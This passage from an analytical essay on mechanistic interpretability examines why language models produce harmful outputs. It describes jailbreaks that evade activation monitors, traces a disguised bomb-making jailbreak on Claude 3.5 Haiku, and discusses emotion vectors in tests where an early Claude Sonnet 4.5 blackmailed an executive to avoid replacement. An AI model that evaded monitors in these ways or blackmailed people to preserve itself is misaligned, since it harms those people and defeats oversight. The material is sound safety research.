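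Their best evidence comes from attacks on monitors that read a model's activations to detect harmful output. In 2024 Bailey and colleagues searched for additions to a prompt that would make the model give a harmful answer while keeping its activations harmless-looking. The monitors, which included probes and sparse autoencoders, then caught almost nothing, and the jailbreaks still worked more than 90% of the time. When the researchers retrained a monitor on all the earlier attacks, they found a new attack that evaded it, and they repeated this more than 70 times. Self-repair after an ablation is further evidence, since the network reaches the same output by another route.

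If many mechanisms can produce a behaviour, finding one of them doesn't explain the tendency, and blocking it may not prevent the next harmful answer. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to make a model safe by removing a single mechanism.

Having several routes to the same output is less of a problem for explaining a particular output, because one run takes one route and an investigator can trace it. A successful attack on a monitor also doesn't necessarily show that the model took a different route. The monitor checks only some of the network's states, so an attack can avoid the pattern the monitor detects without changing the rest of the computation. And because the researchers searched for inputs that would fool the monitors, their success does not show how many routes the model takes on prompts that people actually write.

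### The argument from complexity

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025, AI Frontiers) argues more generally that AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak non-linear connections and produce properties that no component has alone. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by following every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

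They also point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a usable explanation might be a paragraph long. If so short a description captured what the model does, the model could probably have been far smaller. Leaving out the exceptions allows a shorter description, but risks often arise in those unusual cases.

Their last argument rests on the field's record. A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried another dataset. A months-long study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, found a group of components involved in one task, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind later gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

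The point about size is a strong objection to explaining a model completely. It is a much weaker objection to explaining why a model threatened someone in one run and wrote politely in another, because that explanation can leave out everything the two runs share. Experiments are needed to find out how much remains. The point about exceptions is harder to answer, since harmful outputs often are the exceptions. An explanation that fits typical refusals may fail on unusual jailbreaks, and the only safeguard is to test it on them.

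The failures with single neurons are expected if modules exist but don't correspond to individual neurons. The tanh networks had an index of 0.00 at one level of description and 0.47 at another, so a failed search among neurons or heads doesn't rule out modules. The effect of changing the question format in Chinchilla is more worrying, because a real module should keep working when only the wording of the question changes.

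Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend that researchers keep looking inside models using representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them to change a model's behaviour. This approach overlaps with mechanistic explanation, although they present it as an alternative. A weather front is a pattern in an enormous number of molecules, and a meteorologist who explains a storm by warm air rising over cold air is describing parts and what they do. Williams and colleagues likewise hold that no single level of description is the mechanistic one. However, a pattern that changes the behaviour is only part of a mechanism.

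Philosophers have had a similar argument about the brain. *Getting over Atomism* criticises "holist inferences", which conclude that functional decomposition fails because a system's parts are sensitive to context and depend on a wider network. Functional decomposition can succeed even when the parts have these properties. For example, an attention head that copies whichever name the context calls for does the same job on every prompt, even though its output changes.

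Both sides rely on assumptions about how networks are organised. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that a trained network contains an implicit explanation that researchers can extract, while Hendrycks and Hiscott call the existence of processes that humans can understand "just that: an assumption". Experiments so far suggest that the same network can separate some pairs of functions but not others, so it makes sense to test the particular functions that an explanation needs to separate.

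### How much separation is enough

Whether an explanation needs a double dissociation depends on its purpose. A developer who only wants to switch off a harmful behaviour needs an ablation that stops it and spares useful abilities, and doesn't need a second ablation that does the reverse. Removing the refusal direction came close to this one-way separation, since the models refused far less but mostly kept their scores on knowledge and mathematics.

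Claims about separate roles, such as recognising harm and refusing, need a double dissociation, but the separation doesn't have to be complete. The networks that judged motion and colour had a separate block for each judgement and a shared residual, and an accurate explanation would include all three.

When two functions cannot be separated at all, the investigator can treat the parts that perform them as a single component. In the heat example, this means measuring the temperature of the whole room instead of each cubicle. The investigator might then claim that information about the affair enters a group of middle layers and a plan to use it comes out, without assigning roles inside the group. They can test that claim by patching the whole group's activity between the blackmail run and its contrast case. However, this explanation is little help in predicting what would happen if someone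 changed only part of the group.

A researcher can also describe how the network's overall state changes over time. For a recurrent network, they might show that the state settles into one of two stable patterns, depending on a cue early in the task. Silberstein and Chemero would probably not call this description mechanistic, because it doesn't give separate jobs to separate parts. It can still show when the outcome became hard to reverse and which inputs would have changed it.

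Failing to find separate modules can also help a developer predict the side effects of further training. If every intervention that stops a model from writing threats also makes it worse at negotiating, the two behaviours probably rely on some of the same parts of the network, and further training against threats may weaken its negotiating too. The developer can then measure negotiating skill before and after the training, or leave the network unchanged and restrict what the model can send.

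## Putting the parts together: worked explanations of two harmful outputs

Two Anthropic studies show how much progress researchers have made in connecting the components behind a harmful output. One traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku came to answer a request that it normally refuses. The other follows an internal state associated with desperation while a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 decides whether to blackmail someone.

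### Building an attribution graph

To build an attribution graph for one token, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) first replaces the model's MLPs with the features (internal states) of a cross-layer transcoder. This substitute model is easier to interpret but only roughly matches the original. In tests on a small 18-layer model, using prompts chosen to leave out the easiest predictions, the substitute with the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original only half the time.

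They then correct the substitute for a single prompt. They run the original model on that prompt, measure the difference between each real MLP output and the transcoder's version, and add it back as an error term. They also hold the attention patterns fixed at the original model's values. These patterns determine how much each head takes from each earlier token. The corrections guarantee the right output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute it the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected substitute to an approximation of a curve near one point, which can be badly wrong further away.

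With the attention patterns and a few scaling factors fixed, a feature's total input is the sum of the direct contributions from earlier features:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $h_t$ is the input to feature $t$, $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection between them. The sum also includes contributions from the prompt's tokens and from the error terms. Suppose a "harmful request" feature receives 3 from a feature for weapons, 2 from a feature for requests and 1 from an error term. The weapons feature supplies half of the total, and the investigator can then look for what activated it. The error term has no inputs of its own, so the investigator can't trace its contribution any further.

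The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so the last step is to prune it, keeping only the nodes and connections that most influence the chosen token. The pruned graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. It can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group features with similar meanings by hand.

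The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by intervening on that model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs predicted the effects of an intervention reasonably well a few layers later but much worse many layers later.

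### A request recognised too late

Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features to build graphs for a jailbreak that partly worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt asked how to make a bomb but disguised the word "bomb". The model decoded the word and wrote it, gave one sentence of instructions, and then refused to continue. For comparison, they used the same request without the disguise, which the model refused immediately.

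In the contrast case, the graph for the first token of the refusal showed a fairly clear path. Features for bombs and weapons combined with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. The bomb-making features then activated features for dangerous requests. Those, together with features that mark a conversation between a user and an assistant, activated features for refusal.

The graph suggests that the model wrote the disguised word correctly without first representing the idea of a bomb. Several parallel paths each promoted a piece of the word, and the model never combined the pieces into a single internal representation. It also had roughly a 10% chance of misspelling the end of the word, which is easier to understand if it was assembling pieces than if it was copying a word it had already identified.

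Once the model had written the word, it could read the word like any other text, but it still gave instructions. The graph could not show why, because it includes only active features and the researchers wanted to know why the refusal features had stayed inactive. They therefore searched directly for features related to harm or refusal, and found two plausible ones active at the word, at about 30% and 10% of their highest levels in the contrast case. They suspected that the model represented both the subject and the request for instructions, but that its attention heads had not yet connected the two.

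To test this, they activated one of the features for making a bomb just after the model had written the word. Features for harmful requests became active, and the model could now refuse at once. Features that respond to the word "bomb" more generally did not have this effect. At every strength the researchers tried, refusal remained less likely than compliance, with a probability of at most 6%. The comparison supports the idea that the model had not combined the subject with the request.

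However, the successful intervention set the feature to ten times the level it reached later in the same answer. Under Craver and colleagues' matching condition, this shows that the feature can trigger refusal at an extreme level, but it is weaker evidence that the model complied because the feature was not active at its ordinary level.

### Trouble stopping

When the model restated the task at the start of its instructions, the features for making a bomb rose to about 80% of their level in the contrast case, where they had led to refusal. Here the model had only about a 5% chance of refusing, and it continued. After the first word of the instructions proper, about 30% of continuations still avoided giving details. Once the model had named an ingredient, it almost always continued to the end of the clause or sentence. Lindsey and colleagues checked the plausible alternatives at each token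 by hand and concluded that the need to stay grammatical and consistent kept the model from abandoning a sentence it had begun.

The refusal came at the start of the next sentence, with the word "However". In the graph, features for harmful requests combined with features for the start of a sentence to promote this word. The researchers tested the path by setting the new-sentence features to zero, with two different results:

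- With the attention patterns held fixed, the model mostly dropped "However" and refused directly.
- With the attention patterns free to change, the model went on giving instructions.

The second experiment is closer to how the model normally runs, and it suggests that the new-sentence features help start the refusal by changing which positions attention heads attend to. The graph therefore omits a crucial part of how the harmful answer ended.

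The account is also specific to this prompt. When the wording was changed slightly, the model was very likely to refuse as soon as it had restated the task. Lindsey and colleagues chose this case because their method had worked on it. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### A refusal with a different cause

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), published a month later, describes a prompt that disguised the same word differently and was refused by the model. The researchers had planned to use it as a closer contrast case for the successful jailbreak, expecting that it had pushed the model partway towards complying.

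The graph showed instead that this refusal hardly depended on the word "make", and the researchers found no active features specific to making a bomb. If the graph was accurate, the model should also refuse a harmless question about detecting a bomb when it was disguised in the same way. It did, saying that it would not give advice about creating explosives, which the question had not asked for. The model answered the same kind of question helpfully when it was not disguised. The failed jailbreak had therefore made the model more likely to refuse, and further tests of the model's behaviour confirmed this.

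The word "creating" in that refusal shows how refusing a request can lead a model to give a wrong reason for the refusal. According to the graph, the model chose the word by combining the idea of a bomb with a tendency to name something it would refuse. When the researchers strongly suppressed the features for refusing, the model wrote "bomb detection" instead, which was the actual subject of the question.

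The cause of the refusal remains unknown. When the researchers traced the harmful-request features back towards the prompt, they mostly reached error terms. They speculate that the disguise resembled jailbreaks the model had learned to refuse in training, but they found no direct evidence for this.

The same study shows how a mislabelled feature could have hidden the difference between the two refusals. When the researchers looked at examples from a narrow public collection of texts, some features in the graph seemed to be specifically about making bombs. But one of them responded more strongly to a username containing the letters "bomb" than to a direct question about making a bomb. An investigator who trusted the first label could easily have concluded that both refusals had the same cause.

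### The changes that restore refusal

Kumar and Ahuja's method, LOCA, finds a small set of changes that make a jailbreak fail, but it does not trace a path through the network. It uses a sparse autoencoder for each layer and treats the autoencoder's directions as the candidate components. The original request and the jailbreak usually differ in length, so LOCA first matches their tokens, repeating or skipping tokens of the original as needed.

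For each token $i$ of the jailbreak and each direction $v$, the method estimates how much a patch would help:

$$d(i, v) = \underbrace{\left[\nabla_{h_i}\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\cdot v\right]}_{\text{slope}}\ \underbrace{\left[(h'_i - h_i)\cdot v\right]}_{\text{distance}}$$

As before, $p$ and $q$ are the first-token probabilities after the refused request and the jailbreak. $h_i$ is the activation at the jailbreak's token, and $h'_i$ is the activation at the matching token of the original request. The first factor is the rate at which the divergence changes as the activation moves along $v$, and the second is how far the patch would move it. If the rate is −2 and the distance is 1.5, the score is −3, so the patch should reduce the divergence by 3. The patch with the most negative score is the most promising.

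LOCA then repeats four steps:

1. Score every combination of token and direction.
2. Choose the one with the lowest score and patch the activation along that direction only, leaving the rest of it unchanged.
3. Run the remaining layers to get new first-token probabilities.
4. Calculate all the scores again from the changed state and return to step 2.

Recalculating the scores matters because one patch can make another unnecessary. The estimates treat a curved relationship as a straight line, but they are usually good enough. Across 28,000 patches in Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.81, and the errors were largest in the earliest layer tested.

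In that model, LOCA restored refusal after about six changes on average, or six to eight in the early layers. It needed about nine in Gemma 3 27B, ten in Qwen3-8B and twelve in Gemma 2 2B. Two older methods often failed to restore refusal even after 20. Both average the slope over all tokens and choose all their patches at once. LOCA also did worse when Kumar and Ahuja gave it these two limitations. All these figures use the first token as a proxy for refusal.

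Kumar and Ahuja examined a jailbreak that got Llama to explain how to acquire firearms illegally. Two changes in a middle layer were enough to restore refusal. The first strengthened a feature that is active after harmful requests, and the second weakened one that is active after requests to write code. They infer that the jailbreak had suppressed the model's response to harm and made the request look like a harmless programming task. In an earlier layer, the method needed five changes, and the last one strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. One would expect restoring refusal to involve weakening that feature, so they think they probably misinterpreted it.

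LOCA worked about as well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the words of the two requests at random, which raises a more basic doubt. They suggest that most words of a refused request carry a similar safety signal. If so, the patches may add a general signal to refuse without reversing anything this particular jailbreak did. An investigator could test this by taking the patches from a refused request on an unrelated subject. If refusal returned just as easily, the six changes would be a poor explanation of why the model had complied, even though they make it refuse.

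LOCA also doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set. It takes the best next step each time, and a different first step might have led to a smaller set.

### How Anthropic derived the emotion vectors

The blackmail study concerns a tendency, so it follows a few internal states over many runs. Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each word, on 100 topics, in which a character experiences that emotion. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar h_e$ is the average over all stories for emotion $e$, its vector is

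$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}$$

The subtraction removes whatever all the stories have in common. The researchers then recorded activations on emotionally neutral conversations, found the main directions along which those activations varied, and removed those directions from the vectors. They did this to take out influences unrelated to emotion.

Stories about desperation may have other things in common, such as money trouble or short sentences, so the researchers tested the vectors on other material. In one test, a user said they had taken a dose of a painkiller. As the researchers raised the dose to a dangerous level, changing nothing else, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The emotional language hadn't changed, so the vectors must respond to something about what the text means.

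The vectors also affected the model's choices. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

These vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write, including other people's emotions, and do not record a lasting mood.

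### Desperation and calm in the blackmail scenario

The blackmail experiments used an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, again in the role of the email agent Alex. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the released model rarely blackmails anyone in these tests.

The "desperate" vector first became active while the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet about the affair, which fits the vector's role in representing other people. It became active again as the model produced its own reasoning, and its activity rose sharply when the model wrote that only minutes remained and chose blackmail. The activity went back to normal when the model returned to ordinary emails.

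Without steering, this version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across similar scenarios. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate and steering with "calm" lowered it. Jeong (2026, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*) gives the steered rates as 72% with "desperate" and zero with "calm". Goldenberg and Gross (2026, *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*) report the same two figures but attribute the 72% to strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" together. Sofroniew and colleagues describe steering with one vector at a time, which fits Jeong's version better.

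Other vectors had less obvious effects. Moderate steering with the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but with stronger steering the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. A graph of blackmail rates alone would make strong steering look safer than moderate steering. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, perhaps because the model hesitated less.

### Whether the vector caused the unsteered blackmail

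Steering shows what happens when someone adds desperation to the network. To explain the original 22%, an investigator needs to know what would have happened if the desperation that arose without steering had been weaker. Adding calm doesn't show this either, because calm could lower the rate even if desperation hadn't caused the behavior.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show that the two questions can have very different answers. They first built a case in which an internal edit works as an explanation would require. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to apply a series of moves to a simple system and write down the state after each one. They then changed the model's internal record of one state without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model's next step followed from the altered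 state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after similar edits in random directions. When they changed the upcoming move, the result changed to match. The model was evidently using the edited value as the current state in its later computation.

They then examined ordinary steering in two other tasks. Steering made Qwen put verbs into the past tense and made Llama translate from English into Spanish. For comparison, they used the effect of copying in the activations from a run with clear examples of the task, at the chosen layer and every later one:

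| | Qwen, past tense | Llama, translation |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the steering vector, compared with the natural difference between runs | 77 times | 26 times |
| Effect of steering, as a share of copying all the layers | 54% | 82% |
| Effect of copying the chosen layer alone | Less than 2% | Less than 2% |

When Shih and colleagues reduced the steering vectors to the natural size, the vectors also did very little. In both cases, steering changed the output without recreating the state that the model normally has at that layer. The results show that steering can have a large effect even when the natural activation does almost nothing by itself. Shih and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which steering worked well, so the results do not show how common this is, and neither task resembles blackmail.

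The explanation of Claude's output lacks a comparison of the steering strength with the peak that the "desperate" vector reaches in unsteered runs. Sofroniew and colleagues express steering strengths relative to the average size of the residual stream, which helps to compare experiments but doesn't show whether a given strength lies within the vector's ordinary range.

Successful steering also doesn't show that one exact direction is the cause. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, added random perpendicular directions to steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness, and found little difference in the output. This is a modest result, because a random direction may do very little in a space with thousands of dimensions. But it means the name "desperate" needs support from other evidence, such as the texts on which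 the vector is active.

A more direct experiment would start with runs where the model could blackmail the executive. At the tokens where the model weighs its options, the investigator would set the activity along "desperate" to its level in a run without the threat of replacement, changing nothing else. A sharp fall in the blackmail rate from 22% would show that the model's own desperation state had contributed. Raising the same activity in the contrast case to no more than its natural peak would test whether that level is enough to produce blackmail.

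Goldenberg and Gross object to describing Claude's internal states in emotional terms. Human fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and they see no sign of a comparable reorganisation in Claude. They argue that the vectors may only represent what emotion words mean. Even so, a representation of a concept can still be a component of the mechanism that produces blackmail. Their objection does affect how to word the explanation, since "a state that represents desperation made blackmail more likely" is easier to defend than "the model was desperate".

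However, they go beyond the evidence when they say that Claude's emotion representations do not narrow its attention. The study they criticise mainly measured what the model wrote and chose. Attention heads compute their weights from the residual stream, so adding a vector to the stream could well change those weights. Recording the attention patterns with and without steering would help to settle this, and would also reveal part of the mechanism.

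### The Gemma replication

*Gemotions* repeats the study on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. The project derived vectors for the same 171 emotions and tested two of them in the blackmail scenario, with 100 runs for each condition:

| Steering | Blackmail rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract "calm" | 91% | 84–95% |
| Add "desperate" | 89% | 81–94% |
| None | 86% | 78–91% |
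| Add "calm" | 82% | 73–88% |

The order is the one that the Claude results predict, and the project's authors conclude that the spread of nine percentage points demonstrates a causal influence. But even the two most extreme conditions could plausibly differ this much by chance. With $p_1 = 0.91$, $p_2 = 0.82$ and a combined rate of $p = 0.865$, the standard test gives

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}\right)}} = \frac{0.09}{0.048} \approx 1.86$$

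If steering had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 6% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative with small samples, gives about 10%. Both figures are too low, because they compare the highest and lowest of four rates, a pair chosen after the results were known. A test of all four conditions together gives about 25%.

A test that takes the predicted order into account gives a result more favorable to the project. If each condition is scored as more agitated, unchanged or calmer, the trend would arise by chance about 5% of the time. That is borderline, and it depends on a scoring scheme that nobody had fixed in advance. The data are compatible with a small effect but don't establish one.

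The researchers point out that a baseline of 86% leaves little room for an increase. This is a reasonable explanation for the two agitated conditions, but not for "calm", which lowered the rate by only four points out of a possible 86. The 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of 14 points to a rise of six, so at this strength "calm" did not come close to eliminating blackmail in Gemma, although it reportedly did in Claude. Stronger steering might have done more. The researchers also used a version of Gemma with compressed weights and had another model write the stories, so the small effect is weak evidence about whether the Claude finding is correct.

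Two studies of smaller models suggest that it is easier to change a model's tone than its choices. Jeong steered models with up to 3 billion parameters towards emotions such as calm and hostility, and a separate classifier detected the expected change in the text in 37 of 40 comparisons. *Under Pressure* (2026) tested whether models would choose a shortcut. In a model with 2 billion parameters, steering towards pressure raised the probability of the shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7%, and steering towards calm lowered it to 44.8%. In a model with 0.8 billion parameters, both effects were reversed. The experiment used only four prompts, so the reversal may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a "calm" vector makes every model behave better.

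### What each explanation covers

The three methods identify different things, and a complete mechanism would need all of them:

| | Attribution graph | LOCA | Emotion vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it explains | One token at a time in one answer | One successful jailbreak | A rate of blackmail over many runs |
| How the parts connect | Traced, except through attention | Not traced | Not traced |
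| Main intervention | Changing groups of features in the original model | Copying values from a refused request | Adding a vector |
| Largest gap | Causes hidden in attention patterns and error terms | Whether the patches reverse what the jailbreak did | Whether the state matters at its natural strength |

By the standard of Machamer and colleagues, the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku is closer to a mechanism. It has parts, activities and an order. The model writes the word, restates the task, activates the features for a harmful request, and then reaches a new sentence, where it can refuse. The gaps in the account are in known places, so a researcher could apply a better method for analyzing attention there. But the account covers only one answer, and the failed jailbreak shows that little of it may carry over even to a similar prompt.

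The blackmail account covers more runs than the other, but it explains less of the process. Its chain would go from the threatening emails to the "desperate" state, then to the plan, and then to the message. Steering tests only the middle of this chain. Nobody has shown which attention heads or features turn the news of the replacement into activity along the vector, or which later parts then make blackmail more likely than an ordinary plea. With these gaps, the account is still a mechanism sketch in the Stanford Encyclopedia's terms.

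Researchers could fill in the sketch by combining the methods. Patching attention heads between the blackmail run and its contrast case would be a better first step than building an attribution graph, because the graph would not explain the attention patterns. They could then build the graph for the token at which the model commits to blackmail and check whether "desperate" lies on an important path to it.

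A developer who doesn't know the full mechanism could still monitor the "desperate" vector as a warning sign, if tests show that it rises more often before blackmail than before harmless replies. Training the model to keep the vector's activity low is riskier while nobody knows whether the desperate state causes the blackmail, because the training could remove the warning without stopping the blackmail.

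## Choosing between explanations that fit equally well

Even if researchers filled every gap in the blackmail sketch, a quite different mechanism might fit the same experiments equally well. This problem already arises with one of the simplest functions a network can learn.

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, A and B, each of which is 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is "A or B, but not both". Another is "A without B, or B without A". The two algorithms always give the same output, but they go through different steps:

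| A, B | A or B | Both | A without B | B without A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody can tell from the outputs alone which algorithm a network uses. One might expect a look inside the network to settle the question.

### An exhaustive search

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this expectation on networks small enough to search almost completely. Their main example was a network that computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

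They began with the network and looked for algorithms in it. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and kept the circuits that still gave the right output every time. For each of these, they listed every way to read its neurons as logic gates so that each gate's value followed from the gates before it. They found 85 circuits with an average of 536 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

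They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and trying to place the steps of each in every possible group of neurons. They tested each placement with activation patching. Both algorithms fitted the same network perfectly, and 159 placements succeeded.

One reason for these large numbers is that a single neuron can be read as several different logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 when neither input is on, 1 when one is on and 0 when both are. If an investigator counts everything above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes "not both". If the cut-off is 1.5, it computes "neither". Méloux and colleagues describe in full a network in which one neuron fits both readings, with cut-offs of −0.003 and 0.321.

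Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one value for it. By analogy, the explanations of these networks are non-identifiable, because the usual tests don't single one out.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that fit equally well rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs roughly halved the number of circuits but nearly tripled the total number of interpretations.

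These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. In the network described in full, four of 56 possible formulas for exclusive-or passed the patching test. Two of them, "either, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", use the same neurons and differ only in which activations they label "true". The other two describe a different computation, with an extra step in the second hidden layer.

### Rival circuits in language models

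Language models are far too large to search exhaustively for explanations, but researchers can deliberately look for competing ones. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this in GPT-2 for the "Mary and John" task, in which the model must supply the right name. After finding one circuit, they searched for another, penalizing reuse of the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Using either circuit alone, with every other connection set to zero, the model still ranked the right name above the wrong one in every example.

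This does not show that the intact model uses both circuits. Setting about 96% of the connections to zero puts the network in a state that never occurs naturally, and a circuit passes the test if it ranks one name above the other. Circuits that pass stricter tests can overlap more. With another search method, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6% when they only had to get the name right, but 34% when they had to match all the model's output probabilities. The search still found more than one circuit under the stricter test.

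Different small groups of neurons can also be rival explanations of the same output. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three small language models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). Copying in the activations of 12 chosen neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is often changed the answer to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone.

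Such pairs appeared in 13 of 15 cases where the model initially gave the right answer only a small lead, and in 4 of 13 where the lead was large, though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. When an answer is easy to overturn, many different interventions can overturn it, so success with one group of neurons is weak evidence that the group is special.

### Causal abstraction

The patching test for algorithms comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which states what it takes for a simple algorithm to describe a complicated network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use two translations. One, $\tau$, turns states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The other, $\omega$, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The central condition is that for every permitted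 intervention $i$,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network with the intervention and $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm. On the left, the investigator intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result, while on the right they translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. If both sides always give the same result, the algorithm describes the network.

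For example, this network computes exclusive-or with two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = A + B, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ A + B - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

Let $\tau$ translate $h_1 > 0$ as "A or B", $h_2 > 0$ as "both", and $y > 0$ as an output of 1. With both inputs on, $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 1$ and $y = 0$. With only A on, $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$. An interchange is activation patching done on the network and the algorithm alike:

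- In the network, copy $h_2 = 0$ from the run with only A on into the run with both inputs on. The output becomes $y = 2 - 0 = 2$, which translates as 1.
- In the algorithm, start with both inputs on and set "both" to 0, its value when only A is on. "A or B" is still 1, so the output is 1.

The results agree, as they do for every other interchange in this network. Researchers usually report the share of interchanges whose results agree, which is called interchange intervention accuracy.

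The explanation "A without B, or B without A" cannot describe this hidden layer. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both produce $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$, so no translation could recover which input was on.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and colleagues describe one that was given two pairs of objects and learned to decide whether the objects matched in both pairs or differed in both. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Researchers found no groups of neurons that corresponded to these steps, but the algorithm fitted after they rotated the space of a layer's activations.

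### When every algorithm fits

If a rotation is permitted, it is hard to say why a more complicated translation should not be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the translation, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

- One could number the possible inputs one by one, as is true of all finite texts.
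- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition is important because if every input leaves a distinct trace, a translation can in effect look up the input and assign whatever value the algorithm would have at that point. The condition fails in the network with two hidden neurons, which is why one of the algorithms could be ruled out there. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models usually come close to meeting the condition.

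They also tested how easy such translations are to learn, using a reversible neural network as the translation. With it, an algorithm for the "Mary and John" task fitted language models with random weights at an interchange accuracy of 100%, even though those models could not do the task. When the translation had to be linear, the fit approached 100% only in a fully trained model, and it improved roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task.

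Philosophers faced a similar problem decades ago, when Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any physical system carries out almost any computation if "carrying out a computation" is defined loosely enough. A common reply was to require the system's causes and effects to match those of the computation. The new theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if any translation between the system and the computation is allowed.

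Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and even grant that such a network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, but they deny that each one explains what the network does. A good explanation should also predict behaviour in new cases, which limits the translations worth using. If a child really solves the task with two pairs by checking each pair for sameness, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces in the test.

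Results from Sutter and colleagues support this reply. When they trained the translation on one set of names and tested it on others, it fit poorly. Testing it on new examples of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, because the translations for untrained models passed such tests. An investigator should therefore test a translation on inputs that differ from those used to find it, and repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network. If the algorithm fits the untrained copy just as well, the fit is not evidence of what the network has learned.

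Allowing only linear translations is a reasonable default, but it relies on the assumption that networks store information linearly. Some small networks that repeat sequences of symbols store them non-linearly, so a linear search could miss a real mechanism. Sutter and colleagues found no general rule for balancing a translation's fit against its complexity, and recommend deciding case by case.

### What makes a part real

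These results make it harder to say what it means for an explanation to name the right parts.

Realists hold that a network has one correct decomposition and that research should find it. Williams and colleagues quote researchers who hope to find "the true, disentangled features" of a model or to carve it "at its joints". Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a version of this view, arguing that the implicit explanation inside a network is unique.

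Williams and colleagues are pluralists about how to decompose a network. They note that biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true division of nature. Similarly, one decomposition may be best for controlling the network's outputs and another for detecting deception.

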